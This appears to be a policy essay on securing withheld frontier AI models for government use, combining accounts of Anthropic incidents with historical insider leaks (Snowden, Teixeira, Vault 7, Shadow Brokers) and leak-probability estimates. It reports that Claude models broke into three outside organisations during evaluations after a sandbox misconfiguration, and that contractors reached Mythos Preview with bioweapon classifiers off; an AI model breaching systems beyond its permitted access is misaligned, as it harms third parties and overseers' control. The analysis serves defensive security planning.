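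The outcome probably appeared in Anthropic's risk report of 14 August. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), an outside tip in April led the company to a few contractors at data-labelling vendors (firms whose staff rate and write examples for training) who had obtained an API key and used models outside their assigned work. The path stayed open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview without the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the path the same day. It said that nobody had taken model weights, reached customer data or breached its core networks.

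Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is connects this incident with the Discord group, so the match is an inference. It is a fairly strong one because the month, the model and the type of supplier all agree, and 7 to 21 April is exactly two weeks. However, Bloomberg's source described a group of outsiders with help from one contractor, while the risk report apparently concerns several contractors. If these were two incidents, outsiders or contractors got around the restrictions on Mythos twice in its first month.

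Anthropic's response time of ninety minutes was very good, but the company had taken about two weeks to learn of the problem, and did so only through a tip. Tech Brew's *Random Discord group got Anthropic Mythos before CISA* (2026) makes an awkward comparison in its title, as CISA waited until June for full access.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, thought a leak was bound to happen because thousands of people at about 40 companies probably had access to Mythos, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*. His point that wider access makes leaks more likely is sensible, but the known route went through a supplier helping to develop the models, not through those companies. Anthropic could have halved its customer list and still had the same incident. Lindner also said that if a random Discord forum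 had got in, China already had. He offered no evidence for that, and the forum's success shows only that such access was possible.

### Fifty thousand people whom vendors vetted

The August risk report also disclosed a larger problem with the same kind of supplier. From May 2025 to April 2026, about 50,000 people used Anthropic's models through its human feedback platforms while the biological classifiers were off. Vendors, rather than Anthropic, had vetted these users. In April, CBS News had described the vendors that help develop Anthropic's models as "a small number".

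These 50,000 people made around 133 million exchanges, or about 2,700 each. Most could hold open-ended conversations with the models, according to The Next Web. Many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less capable kind of attacker covered by Anthropic's rules on biological weapons. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job at one of its vendors, for example in red-teaming, where testers try to make a model misbehave.

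A setting meant for internal use had turned off the classifiers and stopped them recording what they would have flagged. Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, read everything people had typed. This search flagged 1,197 transcripts. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of the conversations had possible harmful as well as legitimate uses.

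The users seem to have been overwhelmingly honest, which is reassuring, but the result is much weaker evidence about whether anyone was supervising them. Anthropic had not chosen these users and barely supervised them, so for eleven months their access came close to release, at least for biology. Anthropic could still cut them off, though, and check the transcripts afterwards.

The April incident does not show how often a government's contractors would let outsiders in. The vendors involved worked for a company and helped to train its models. A contractor with staff on a classified network has to satisfy stricter rules, and a stranger who guessed a model's location on that network would still need a way to reach it. The difference is smaller on an unclassified platform like GenAI.mil, but the department can still require people to use its own logins and machines.

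It does show how access restrictions can fail along a chain of suppliers. Anthropic chose its partners carefully and wrote restrictions for them, but people further along the chain reached the model through arrangements made for another purpose. Agencies depend on similar arrangements when integrators, toolmakers and support staff need access. An agency is also exposed to weaknesses in the developer's own supply chain. It could vet all its own users and still have the model leak through a data-labelling firm it had never heard of.

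### Whether a specialised host protects the weights better

There is still a good case for leaving the weights with a specialised host. A developer or large cloud company can employ full-time security teams and spread their cost over many customers. If each agency ran its own copy, each would have to build that protection itself, and a thief could target the least secure copy.

ai.rud.is lists ten controls that Anthropic described for its weights. They include limits on outgoing data, approval by two people before anyone gets access to the weights, hardware security keys, and a fresh login every hour for privileged cloud accounts. Few agencies could quickly reproduce all of that for a single model.

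The known incidents offer some support. The contractors in April gained use of Mythos Preview but not its weights. In October, AI agents reached Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. Researchers at the firm Cathedral ran the exercise, according to the news digest *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (AiSeek, 2026). They saw data including meeting notes, job offers and Slack messages, but Anthropic said they had not accessed source code or weights. If a company keeps its systems separate, an intruder who gets into its human resources files would still have much more to do to reach the weights.

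However, neither incident tested the weights against the attackers that matter most here, the sophisticated insiders and most capable state attackers that a defence ministry plans for. Anthropic designed its present protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. It excluded those more capable attackers, and said that no frontier developer could yet stop them. The company also redacted caveats on six of the ten controls, so outsiders will find it hard to judge how strong the controls are.

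A specialised supplier can also make basic mistakes. Claude models broke into three outside organisations during evaluations after a misconfiguration in a third party's test environment gave them internet access, as Anthropic explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The environment belonged to Irregular, the security firm with a co-author on RAND's report about protecting weights. Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic's July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* reports six affected runs among the 141,006 that Anthropic reviewed.

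Six incidents in 141,006 is a low rate, but the delay in finding them is more worrying. According to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, Anthropic reported that the earliest incident went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. It has since planned new rules for outside testers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*.

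Anthropic expects its exposure to increase as it adds computing power from providers whose security varies. A large host is a more valuable target than a single agency because one theft could yield several developers' models. An intelligence agency may have guarded buildings, isolated networks and staff who have passed years of vetting, so it could well be better than a commercial host at stopping insiders, though worse at running AI systems safely.

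Agencies can keep a cloud company's specialists by having the company run the model with cleared staff in a separate facility that only the government uses. This adds a copy of the weights and a new group of administrators.

The absence of a known theft is weak evidence of security, because a skilled thief would leave few signs. A more useful test would have the same independent team try to steal a harmless dummy file, as large as the weights, from a commercial host and from an agency's own system, both from outside and with an insider's login. The testers should record how far they got and how long it took anyone to notice. A fair comparison would also need the number of people at each site who can access the weights on their own, the number of copies, and the caveats that Anthropic redacted, which cleared reviewers could read without publishing. If the host stopped the insider as reliably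 as the outsider, an agency would have little reason to hold the weights itself. If the host failed only against the insider, it could probably still hold the weights securely with fewer privileged staff and stricter vetting.

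## What the Snowden, Teixeira and hacking-tool leaks show

A government that gives its staff a withheld model will probably protect it the way it already protects secrets, by vetting people, having them work in guarded buildings and applying the need-to-know rule, which limits cleared people to what their task requires. Between 2012 and 2023, these methods failed badly in the United States at least four times. Edward Snowden and Jack Teixeira leaked mostly documents. The other two leaks exposed CIA and NSA hacking tools. People can use a stolen tool that they could never have built, so the tool leaks more closely resemble the loss of a model.

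### Edward Snowden, 2012 to 2013

The fullest official account of Snowden's leak is the House Intelligence Committee's *Review of the Unauthorized Disclosures* (2016), which the committee published with heavy redactions. At the end of March 2012, Snowden moved to Hawaii to work at an NSA site as a systems administrator for the computer company Dell. His job included moving large numbers of files between internal servers, which required him to copy a lot of data but not to read it. He also had no need for his colleagues' private files.

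According to the committee, Snowden began mass downloads on 12 July 2012. His methods did not require advanced computer skills. He used wget and DownThemAll, two ordinary bulk-download programs that the NSA provided on its classified networks for administrators' legitimate work. He wrote short scripts to fetch internal web pages that were numbered consecutively. He then used his administrator privileges to search other employees' personal network drives, and persuaded several colleagues to give him their login details.

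Taking the files out of the building was harder, because the NSA logged what users did on its standard workstations. In August 2012 Snowden got a desktop computer that displayed a virtual machine running elsewhere. Many desks in Hawaii had the same setup, so he needed no special approval, and the committee found that it created a loophole he could exploit. In March 2013 he moved to the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton as an analyst. The job gave him access to more documents but not to a computer of this kind, so he drove twenty minutes back to his old desk after hours to remove them.

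Software that looks for unusual behaviour is least useful against someone whose normal work looks like theft. The NSA's systems raised no alarm about Snowden's traffic because moving large amounts of data was his job. A fellow administrator did notice that his network drive held far more than most people's and asked him about it, but Snowden gave an explanation that fitted his job.

Snowden's vetting was also poor. In 2010 the CIA, his former employer, refused him access to its information because of an entry in the agencies' shared clearance database. A contractor reinvestigated him the following year and reported nothing derogatory. Its investigators never tried to verify his CIA employment or speak to his supervisors there, and they obtained character references only from his mother and his girlfriend. Less than a year later he was an administrator at the NSA.

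Snowden flew to Hong Kong in May 2013. Booz Allen reported him to the NSA's security office on 5 June, the day the journalist Glenn Greenwald published the first story and 328 days after the first mass download. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016) dates the copying from August 2012 to May 2013, so he may have started a few weeks later than the committee thought, but either way he had most of a year before he was reported.

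#### The count of 1.5 million documents

The committee wrote that Snowden removed about 1.5 million documents, and the inspector general used the same figure, but it is much less certain than it looks. Barton Gellman, one of the four journalists who received documents from Snowden, wrote in The Century Foundation's *House Intelligence Committee's Terrible, Horrible, Bad Snowden Report* that the most senior intelligence officials had repeatedly admitted they could only guess. Michael Flynn, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, had said officials assumed that Snowden took everything he could reach. Keith Alexander, the NSA's director at the time of the leak, later said that nobody really knew what Snowden took. The NSA could accurately count only what he had "touched, what he may have downloaded", which was more than a million documents, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's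 *The Lie About Edward Snowden That Just Won't Die*.

Snowden's lawyer, Ben Wizner, called the figure "nonsensical" in The Intercept's *House Intel Panel Blasts Snowden in New Report* (2016). Wizner was not neutral, but Alexander had no reason to help Snowden, so his remark is stronger evidence against the figure. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, also put the number at about 1.5 million. Newsweek's *How Much Did Snowden Take* noted that both this number and the higher one officials had given earlier were estimates.

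The figure of 1.5 million documents is probably best read as a rough upper limit. By August 2016, the press had published or cited less than a tenth of one percent of them, or fewer than 1,500. But the Defense Department could not tell which of the others someone else had obtained, so it reviewed all 1.5 million. A reliable NSA record of what Snowden copied might have saved much of that work.

The committee's report has other weaknesses. Its staff did not interview Snowden or his colleagues, but relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with the colleagues. Gellman said he had seen records that contradicted what the committee wrote about Snowden's schooling and his discharge from the army, and Snowden called the report "rifled with obvious falsehoods", according to The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is "Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods"* (2016). Most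 of this dispute is about Snowden's character and motives, but the account of how he copied the files is based on the NSA's forensic work. That account matters just as much whatever his motives were.

#### What the NSA changed

After the Snowden leak, the NSA started 40 projects to tighten its security, and in June 2015 it told Congress it had completed 34 of them. The Department of Defense Inspector General then checked seven that concerned people with special privileges on the network. The NSA had carried out two effectively and two partly. It had not effectively carried out the other three, which were meant to monitor privileged users, reduce their number, and reduce the number of people allowed to move data with removable media.

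The NSA did not know how many privileged users it had before the reforms. Officials said they had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet that they no longer had. The list of people who could use removable media had become corrupted in the months before the leak. The agency withdrew some users' privileges, made them reapply, and reported the number who regained access as a reduction. The number of privileged users then rose steadily. Auditors also found unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited.

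NSA managers called their progress "a good news story" and said they had acted quickly because the threat was urgent. That reply is partly fair, and the inspector general agreed that no agency could eliminate the risk from insiders. But three years after its worst leak, and with Congress watching, the NSA still could not produce a reliable before-and-after count of its administrators. A civilian department with a new AI platform may well do worse.

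The committee thought fairly simple measures would have greatly reduced what Snowden took, or stopped him altogether. It listed automatically detecting misuse of downloading tools, disabling ports on workstations that didn't need them, and requiring two people to approve any transfer to removable media.

### Jack Teixeira, 2022 to 2023

Some of Snowden's documents came from the Joint Worldwide Intelligence Communications System (JWICS), a top secret network that many agencies share. Nearly a decade later, Jack Teixeira leaked material from the same network. He was a junior airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who maintained computer systems for an intelligence unit. The Air Force Inspector General's *Unauthorized Disclosure of National Security Information* (2023) explains that he needed access to JWICS to keep it running. He did not need to read the intelligence on it, but nothing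 in the system stopped him from doing so.

The FBI believed Teixeira began posting classified information on Discord, a chat service, as early as February 2022. At first he typed out paragraphs in his own words. Around January 2023 he began posting photographs of documents, some about troop locations in a war then under way. He had reportedly started taking documents home because he worried about being caught transcribing them at work. FBI agents arrested him on 13 April 2023, about fourteen months after the first posts.

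Unlike Snowden's colleagues, Teixeira's had seen plenty. The inspector general described four incidents:

- In July or August 2022 somebody saw him reading intelligence on top secret websites. His supervisor heard about it but wrote nothing down.
- On 15 September a colleague saw him copying information onto a sticky note. A member of the unit told him to shred it, but nobody checked what it said or whether he had shredded it.
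- On 25 October he asked unusually detailed questions at an intelligence briefing and tried to answer others, apparently from material he had no reason to know. His superiors ordered him to stop his "deep dives".
- On 30 January 2023 a colleague saw him reading intelligence again.

The unit wrote internal memoranda on the last three incidents. After the fourth, members of the unit gave security officials a much milder version of events and did not share the memoranda. The officials took no further action. The inspector general concluded that three people in Teixeira's supervisory chain knew they had a duty to report him and intentionally did not, fearing that security officials might "overreact".

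An accurate report in September 2022 would have reached security officials about seven months before Teixeira's arrest. If they had cut off his access then, he would probably never have posted the photographs, which he began posting only around January. The inspector general's conclusion was slightly more cautious: proper reporting could have shortened the disclosures by several months. The U.S. Air Force's *Results of Investigation into A1C Texiera’s Unit following unauthorized disclosure* adds that investigators found no evidence that his supervisors knew he was posting anything. They had noticed that he was too curious, but that did not seem very strange in their unit.

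The unit had encouraged its computer staff to attend weekly intelligence briefings so that they would understand why their work mattered. The briefings gave them more secret information than their jobs required, and made it awkward to tell one of them that he had no business reading intelligence. Many in the unit believed that a clearance and a login entitled a person to read whatever they could find on JWICS.

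The Air Force Inspector General traced part of the confusion to the need-to-know rule. A 1995 executive order requires the person who holds a secret to judge whether someone asking for it needs it. That makes sense when a clerk guards a cabinet, but on a digital network the reader can open the file without anyone making that judgement.

Other controls were missing too. On night shifts, a crew of three was sometimes alone in the facility, and its members could work unsupervised for hours. Nobody monitored what they printed. Teixeira got his clearance despite some negative information in his background check, which his unit never saw. In group discussions with 199 members of the wing, 80% said their security training was ineffective.

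The Air Force disciplined 15 people, from sergeants to colonels. It removed the wing's commander and reassigned the intelligence group's mission to other units. It also said it would better enforce need-to-know rules for electronic and printed material. Teixeira pleaded guilty to six federal charges in March 2024, and a judge in Boston sentenced him to 15 years in prison that November.

### The CIA's Vault 7 tools, 2016 to 2017

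On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing internal material about the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. The material came from the Center for Cyber Intelligence, the part of the agency that builds such tools. Most of what WikiLeaks published over the following months was manuals, notes and descriptions, with some source code.

The CIA's WikiLeaks Task Force finished an internal report that October, and Senator Ron Wyden released a redacted version in 2020. It found that the centre had put building weapons ahead of securing its own systems. Users shared administrator passwords, most of the sensitive cyber weapons were not kept in separate compartments, and the centre had no effective controls on removable media. Old data stayed available to users indefinitely. The centre had also failed to prepare a response in case its tools became public.

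The system that held the stolen data did not monitor user activity and lacked robust server auditing, so the task force could say only that the thief had taken at least 180 gigabytes and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes. The upper figure is nearly 190 times the lower one, a much wider gap than in the dispute over how many documents Snowden took. The CIA learned of the loss when WikiLeaks announced it. The task force wrote that the agency might still not have known if a foreign state had stolen the data and kept quiet.

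A jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former developer at the centre, in July 2022, after an earlier jury had failed to agree on the main charges. According to the prosecution, he had administrator rights over systems that held the tool archive. In April 2016, after a bitter dispute at work, managers took those rights away. But he had kept a way in, and on 20 April he used it to return part of the system to an earlier state in which he still had them. He copied the backup files, restored the system and deleted logs. WikiLeaks began publishing 321 days later. In February 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years, which also covered a separate conviction for possessing images of child sexual abuse.

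Developers need to work on source code, but few need to be able to copy a whole archive of it. When Schulte's managers saw a problem with him, they took the obvious step of withdrawing his privileges. This failed because they did not know all the ways he could get in.

The task force judged with moderate confidence that WikiLeaks did not have the folder containing the finished versions of the tools. The centre had protected that folder better, and the extra protection seems to have worked even though the rest of the system failed.

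The agency also had plenty of warning. Schulte copied the archive almost three years after Snowden's leak, and the task force admitted that the CIA had been too slow to adopt safeguards it knew it needed after breaches at other agencies. According to the House Intelligence Committee, the CIA's inspector general reported in August 2016 that the agency still did not require a second proof of identity, such as a physical token, from users of its main systems. The theft had happened four months earlier, and nobody had noticed it yet.

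### The Shadow Brokers and the NSA's tools

In August 2016 an anonymous group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published a set of hacking tools and offered to auction more. Security researchers soon connected the tools to the NSA. Nobody has publicly established who took them or how. Government Executive (2017) stated in passing that the breach had been traced to Russian sources, but the American government has published no such finding. Reuters reported in September 2016 that investigators were looking at whether an NSA operative had carelessly left the tools on a remote computer, where Russian hackers found them. An insider may instead have taken them.

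So for this leak it isn't possible to say what access the person had or which control failed. Two prosecutions from the same period show that others had been removing secrets from the NSA. Harold Martin, a contractor, took classified material home for about twenty years before his arrest in August 2016. Nghia Pho, an employee who helped develop hacking tools, did so for about five years. Martin was sentenced to nine years in prison and Pho to five and a half. Prosecutors charged neither with giving anything to the Shadow Brokers.

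The aftermath of the leak is much better documented. On 14 April 2017 the group published EternalBlue, a program that exploited a flaw in Windows file sharing. It let an attacker take over a vulnerable machine across a network without a password. Microsoft had patched the flaw on 14 March. The Washington Post reported that the NSA had used the tool for more than five years and told Microsoft about the flaw only after learning of the theft.

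Attackers began using EternalBlue on a large scale within weeks of the leak. On 12 May, a program called WannaCry began using it to spread from one computer to the next, locking the machines and demanding money. Britain's National Audit Office reported that the attack hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries and disrupted at least a third of National Health Service trusts in England. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

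NotPetya followed on 27 June. The attackers got it into Ukrainian companies through an infected update to an accounting program, and it then spread partly through EternalBlue and another leaked tool. In February 2018 the White House blamed the Russian military and put the damage at billions of dollars. The NSA's tools were not responsible for all of that damage, because NotPetya also collected passwords from infected machines and used them to reach computers that had the patch.

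WannaCry struck 59 days after Microsoft's patch and NotPetya 105 days after it. A leaked tool can therefore do enormous harm even if its holder warns the software's maker shortly before publication. Many organisations are slow to install patches, and hospitals can't easily switch off old machines.

The NSA may also have exposed some of the tools by using them. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group it called Buckeye, which others have linked to China, was using versions of some of the same tools by March 2016, five months before the Shadow Brokers appeared. Symantec thought Buckeye had probably reconstructed them from traces of NSA attacks on its own networks or others it could observe. If so, Buckeye got them without stealing anything from the NSA's computers.

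A government that used a withheld model to write attack programs would run the same risk each time it launched one. The target could keep and study the program without learning that a model had written it.

### How the four cases compare

The table sets the cases side by side. The entries on the Vault 7 leaker follow the prosecution's account.

| | Snowden | Teixeira | Vault 7 | Shadow Brokers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
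| Who leaked | Contractor's systems administrator | Junior airman in computer support | CIA software developer | Not publicly established |
| Access the job required | Moving files between servers | Maintaining a top secret network | Work on particular tools | Unknown |
| Access the person had | Internal pages, colleagues' drives and borrowed logins | Intelligence across the network | Backups of the tool archive | Unknown |
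| Main failure | No control caught bulk copying by an administrator | Supervisors did not report fully; nobody monitored printing | Shared passwords, no user monitoring, a way back in after removal of rights | Unknown |
| Time until discovery | 328 days, on the committee's date | About 14 months to the arrest | 321 days to publication | Unknown |
| What changed | 40 security projects, of which auditors found several incomplete | 15 people disciplined, unit taken off its mission | Critical internal review | Microsoft patched the flaw; changes inside the NSA are not public |

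### Where the comparison with a model holds

All three identified leakers were technical staff. They had broad access because they maintained the systems or wrote the software, and they knew where the monitoring was weak. The equivalent people in a model rollout are the administrators and the host's engineers. An agency that puts all its effort into vetting three million ordinary users could overlook a few hundred people who can do much more damage.

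Excess access may be even harder to avoid with a model than with documents. A supervisor can ask whether a computer technician needs to read a document about troop positions, but a general-purpose model has no single subject to compare with a person's job. Unless somebody has set up different versions, a logistics officer who needs the model to compare maintenance contracts has the same access as a colleague who needs it to search software for flaws. On JWICS, Teixeira's unit confused being able to open a file with being allowed to read it. Users of a model could easily make the same mistake and assume they are allowed to ask any question the model will answer.

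The social side of the Teixeira case seems to apply to AI models almost unchanged. The people who held back what they knew about him feared that security officials would overreact. Someone who notices a colleague asking a model odd questions may well have the same fear, and will have a weaker basis for judging what is odd. The Pentagon tells its staff to experiment with AI as much as they can. Like the weekly briefings in Massachusetts, this helps morale and learning but makes curiosity a poor warning sign.

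Late discovery would also matter. If a user with a valid account sent a withheld model 500 scripted requests a day and kept the answers, they would collect 164,000 exchanges in 328 days, the time Snowden had. That is slightly more than the roughly 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in its February 2026 disclosure, and it might be enough for a rival that wanted only one skill.

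Anthropic discovered its contractors' misuse of Mythos Preview much sooner, but only through an outsider's tip. In the older cases, too, a newspaper, a website or the readers of a chat group revealed what the agencies' own monitoring had missed.

### Where the comparison weakens

Snowden and Schulte succeeded because they could copy the files they could reach. Someone with ordinary query access to a model can't copy the model. If Snowden had used wget on a well-designed model service, he would have collected its answers, not its weights. Most of the three million people in a large rollout would have only query access, so their access would be considerably less dangerous than three million copies of a secret file.

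The protection does not extend to the host's staff. Schulte copied the archive's backups rather than the live archive, and a host of a frontier model is likely to keep backups too. The size of the weights is also less of an obstacle than it might seem. The trillion-weight model in the earlier example takes up one terabyte, while estimates for Vault 7 range from 180 gigabytes to 34 terabytes. An unmonitored insider with removable media could copy the full terabyte.

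The holder of a model can also switch off query access, as Anthropic did for every customer in June 2026. No agency could do that with Snowden's documents or EternalBlue once they had leaked. This is probably the most important difference between a model behind an interface and the material that leaked in these cases. But switching off access works only if the holder knows about every account and succeeds in disabling it. The NSA could not count its privileged users, and Schulte's managers thought they had switched off his access when they had not. Nor can the holder recall answers that somebody has already saved, any more than an agency can recall leaked documents.

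The host of a model can also keep a complete record of requests and answers, which the agencies lacked. After a leak, investigators would not have to guess whether a suspect took 180 gigabytes or 34 terabytes of answers. The record has to be kept where the suspect cannot alter it, because Schulte deleted logs he could reach. Shared logins would also undermine the record, as they did at the CIA.

If the weights did escape, they could do more harm than EternalBlue. EternalBlue exploited one flaw, and patching a computer protected it. A model that is good at finding flaws would keep finding new ones, and no patch would stop that. Its value to a thief would still decline as defenders and rival developers caught up, perhaps within months at the 2026 pace of development, but by then it could have produced many tools as harmful as EternalBlue.

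Motives may also differ. Snowden said he wanted the public to know what its government was doing, which people could not learn from a file of weights. Fewer people would leak weights out of conscience, although someone who believed powerful models should belong to everyone might. Teixeira wanted to impress his online friends, and Schulte, by the prosecution's account, wanted revenge. Either motive could also lead someone to leak a model. So could money, since a rival company or foreign state would presumably pay far more for weights than for most documents.

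### Leaks that stay hidden

These four cases are famous because they ended in public leaks, so they are a biased sample that leaves out offices that have kept their secrets. Many of the faults that investigators found after each leak must also exist in offices where nobody has stolen anything. The auditors who visited the NSA in 2016 found unlocked racks at most of the sites they chose but reported no theft at any of them. Mass leaks are rare even though shared passwords and idle curiosity are common, so sloppy habits don't mean that a department will soon lose its model.

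The known cases are also biased the other way, because a leaker who wants attention reveals the leak, while a spy tries to hide it. Martin took material home for two decades before anyone stopped him, and the CIA's task force thought a thief who kept quiet might never have been noticed. Hidden theft is the more worrying kind for a model, because a state that stole the weights would have strong reason to run them secretly. The number of such thefts is unknown and could be zero.

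The cases are good evidence of how insiders get secrets out, but not of how often they do it. Estimating that would also require counting everyone who had similar access and never leaked.

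## The number of users and the chance of a leak

The American government has counted the people who hold security clearances, which makes it possible to estimate, very roughly, how often they leak. The total reached 5,150,379 in October 2013. In a review, the Office of Management and Budget warned that growth in the number of clearance-holders raised costs and exposed classified information (Aftergood 2014). By 2015 the total had fallen to 4,249,053, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink*.

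### Who holds a clearance

A security clearance is an official decision that a person is trustworthy enough to see classified information up to a certain level. Information is confidential if its disclosure could damage national security, secret if it could cause serious damage, and top secret if it could cause exceptionally grave damage. Investigators check the person's background, more thoroughly for top secret, and an official then decides whether the person qualifies.

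Someone who qualifies for a clearance is "eligible", but that alone does not let them read classified information. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees clearances, counts people as "in access" only once they have also been briefed into classified information. Those who are eligible but not in access include people supporting the military who might suddenly need access. Even people in access are supposed to see only what they need to know for their work. The table gives the official count for 1 October 2019, from ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2019 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2020).

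| Group | Confidential or secret | Top secret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government and military staff in access | 1,090,170 | 605,579 | 1,695,749 |
| Contractors in access | 472,398 | 472,576 | 944,974 |
| Others in access | 135,230 | 173,803 | 309,033 |
| Everyone in access | 1,697,798 | 1,251,958 | 2,949,756 |
| Eligible but not in access | 1,162,079 | 132,102 | 1,294,181 |
| Everyone eligible | 2,859,877 | 1,384,060 | 4,243,937 |

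Contractors made up about 32% of the people in access. The real share is probably higher, because most of the people counted as "others" are government or contractor staff whose records don't show which. Contractors were only 24% of eligible people, but about 92% of eligible contractors were in access, compared with 59% of eligible government and military staff. If an agency opened a model to everyone in access at top secret, at least 38% of the users would be contractors.

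No later report in this series is public. Even the 2019 edition was released only because the Federation of American Scientists requested it under the Freedom of Information Act, according to ClearanceJobs' *How many people have a security clearance* (2021). The Federation of American Scientists (2018) reported that officials had held back an earlier edition, finished in October 2017, because they disagreed about whether its figures for individual agencies were too sensitive.

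Some newer official figures exist, but they cover different groups. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, gave a total of about 5.4 million for 1 October 2022 in *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025). That total includes people eligible for a "sensitive position", whether or not they can see classified information. The Performance Accountability Council, which runs the government's vetting reforms, published a chart for the Pentagon alone in its *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The chart leaves out the NSA and three other intelligence agencies, and includes people who have left their jobs but are still eligible.

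ClearanceJobs interpreted the Pentagon figures for early fiscal 2026 as showing about 5.5 million people eligible for access to classified information, though only 2.2 to 2.4 million have had that access in recent years. The Pentagon puts its whole workforce at 3 to 3.5 million, so many of the eligible people have probably left. The number of eligible people is therefore a poor guide to how many could leak something today.

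People with a clearance still need permission to use a particular system. Someone with a top secret clearance, for example, needs an account on a top secret network and should get one only if their work requires it. Many people who use unclassified platforms have no clearance. Some of them hold "public trust" positions, in which misconduct could damage confidence in the government but not national security.

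These people do go through vetting, but they often start work before it is finished. The Performance Accountability Council estimates, from incomplete data, that about 80% of workers going through vetting can start after a preliminary decision while the full investigation continues. If an agency put a withheld model on an unclassified platform, it might know much less about a new user than about a typical clearance-holder.

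### The formula

Suppose that N people use a model, and that each has the same small probability p of leaking it in a given year, regardless of what the others do. One person gets through the year without leaking with probability 1 − p. All N of them do so with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance that at least one person leaks is:

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

If each of N users has a chance p of leaking the model, the chance of at least one leak is close to N × p as long as N × p is well below 1, so doubling the number of users roughly doubles the chance. For larger groups the chance levels off because it cannot exceed 100%, but the expected number of leaks (N × p) keeps growing.

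An agency can find out N, at least if its users don't share accounts. Estimating p is much harder.

### A higher and a lower estimate of p

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, estimated how long a large conspiracy could stay secret. He took three real cases that insiders had exposed and assumed that each had at least an even chance of being exposed by the time it was. For PRISM, the NSA surveillance programme that Snowden revealed, he assumed that the agency's entire staff of about 30,000 had known the secret for six years. This gave a chance of 4.09 in a million per year that any one person would expose it.

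Thirty thousand people over six years make 180,000 person-years, so an even chance of one leak in that time means a p of about 3.9 in a million. Grimes's figure differs a little because it comes from a slightly different equation.

Grimes's other cases were the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, and a scandal over unsound forensic work at the FBI. The Tuskegee figure was 4.20 in a million, and the FBI figure was 245 in a million, about 60 times the PRISM figure. He used the PRISM figure, the lowest of the three, to be generous to conspirators.

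Readers found a mistake within days. In *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, Jonathan Jones, posting as nmrqip (2016), pointed out that some of the curves showed the total chance of exposure falling over time, which is impossible. The mistake affected conspiracies whose membership changes. Grimes fixed the equations that March in *Correction* (2016). His estimate of p did not change because it assumes a group of constant size.

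The data behind the estimate are a bigger problem. In *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, Robbins (2017) objected that the head counts were guesswork, since only hundreds or even tens of people might have known about PRISM. He also objected that Grimes had no data on conspiracies that stayed secret. If only 300 people knew about PRISM, p would be about a hundred times higher, but including successful conspiracies would lower it by an unknown amount. Grimes acknowledged both problems. In the online comments, Chris Bauch, who handled Grimes's paper for the journal, argued that three estimates were better than none. The economist Richard Tol replied that three cases were too few to support any conclusion.

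It is also unclear how well the estimate applies to a model. Grimes's cases involved misconduct, which gives some people a moral reason to leak. *Suspicious conspiracy theories* discusses the philosopher Charles Pigden's idea that a conspiracy is "defectible" if its members have little to lose and much to gain by defecting. If that is right, p depends on the secret as well as on the person. A withheld model would attract fewer whistleblowers than PRISM did, but probably more leakers who want money.

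The lower estimate comes from counting known leakers. Snowden and Teixeira both leaked in bulk within about ten years, when roughly 4.24 million people were eligible for access. Two leakers in 42.4 million person-years gives a p of about 5 in 100 million a year. The number of eligible people varied, but this has little effect on the estimate because the official totals between 2013 and 2019 stayed between 4.03 million and 5.15 million. ODNI's *Fiscal Year 2018 Annual Report on Security Clearance Determinations* (2019) gives the lowest total, for 2017.

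The small number of leakers matters more. With only two events, a standard 95% interval for the rate runs from about 0.6 to 17 in 100 million. The rate also depends on who is counted. Adding the Vault 7 leaker and whoever supplied the Shadow Brokers (if that was one insider) would bring the number of leakers to four, and adding Harold Martin and Nghia Pho, who took NSA material home, would make it six. Dividing by only the 1.25 million people in access at top secret would also be reasonable, since most of the others could not have reached such material. Six people in 12.5 million person-years gives about 48 in 100 million, which is still only an eighth of Grimes's rate.

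Grimes's rate looks too high for known bulk leaks. Applied to the 2.95 million people with access, it gives about 12 leaks a year, or 120 in a decade, but the public knows of only a handful. Either most of them stay hidden or the rate is wrong for bulk leaks. If only one bulk leak in ten became known, the lower estimate would rise to 50 in 100 million. Small leaks, such as an official telling a reporter about one document, are surely far more common than either estimate implies.

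### Three sizes of rollout

The table applies both rates to a few specialist teams, a large group of technical staff, and the 1.7 million people who had used GenAI.mil by the end of August 2026. It uses Grimes's figure rounded to 4 in a million.

| Users | Chance of a leak in a year at 4 in a million | Chance of a leak in a year at 5 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0.12% | 0.0015% |
| 20,000 | 7.7% | 0.1% |
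| 1,700,000 | 99.9% | 8.1% |

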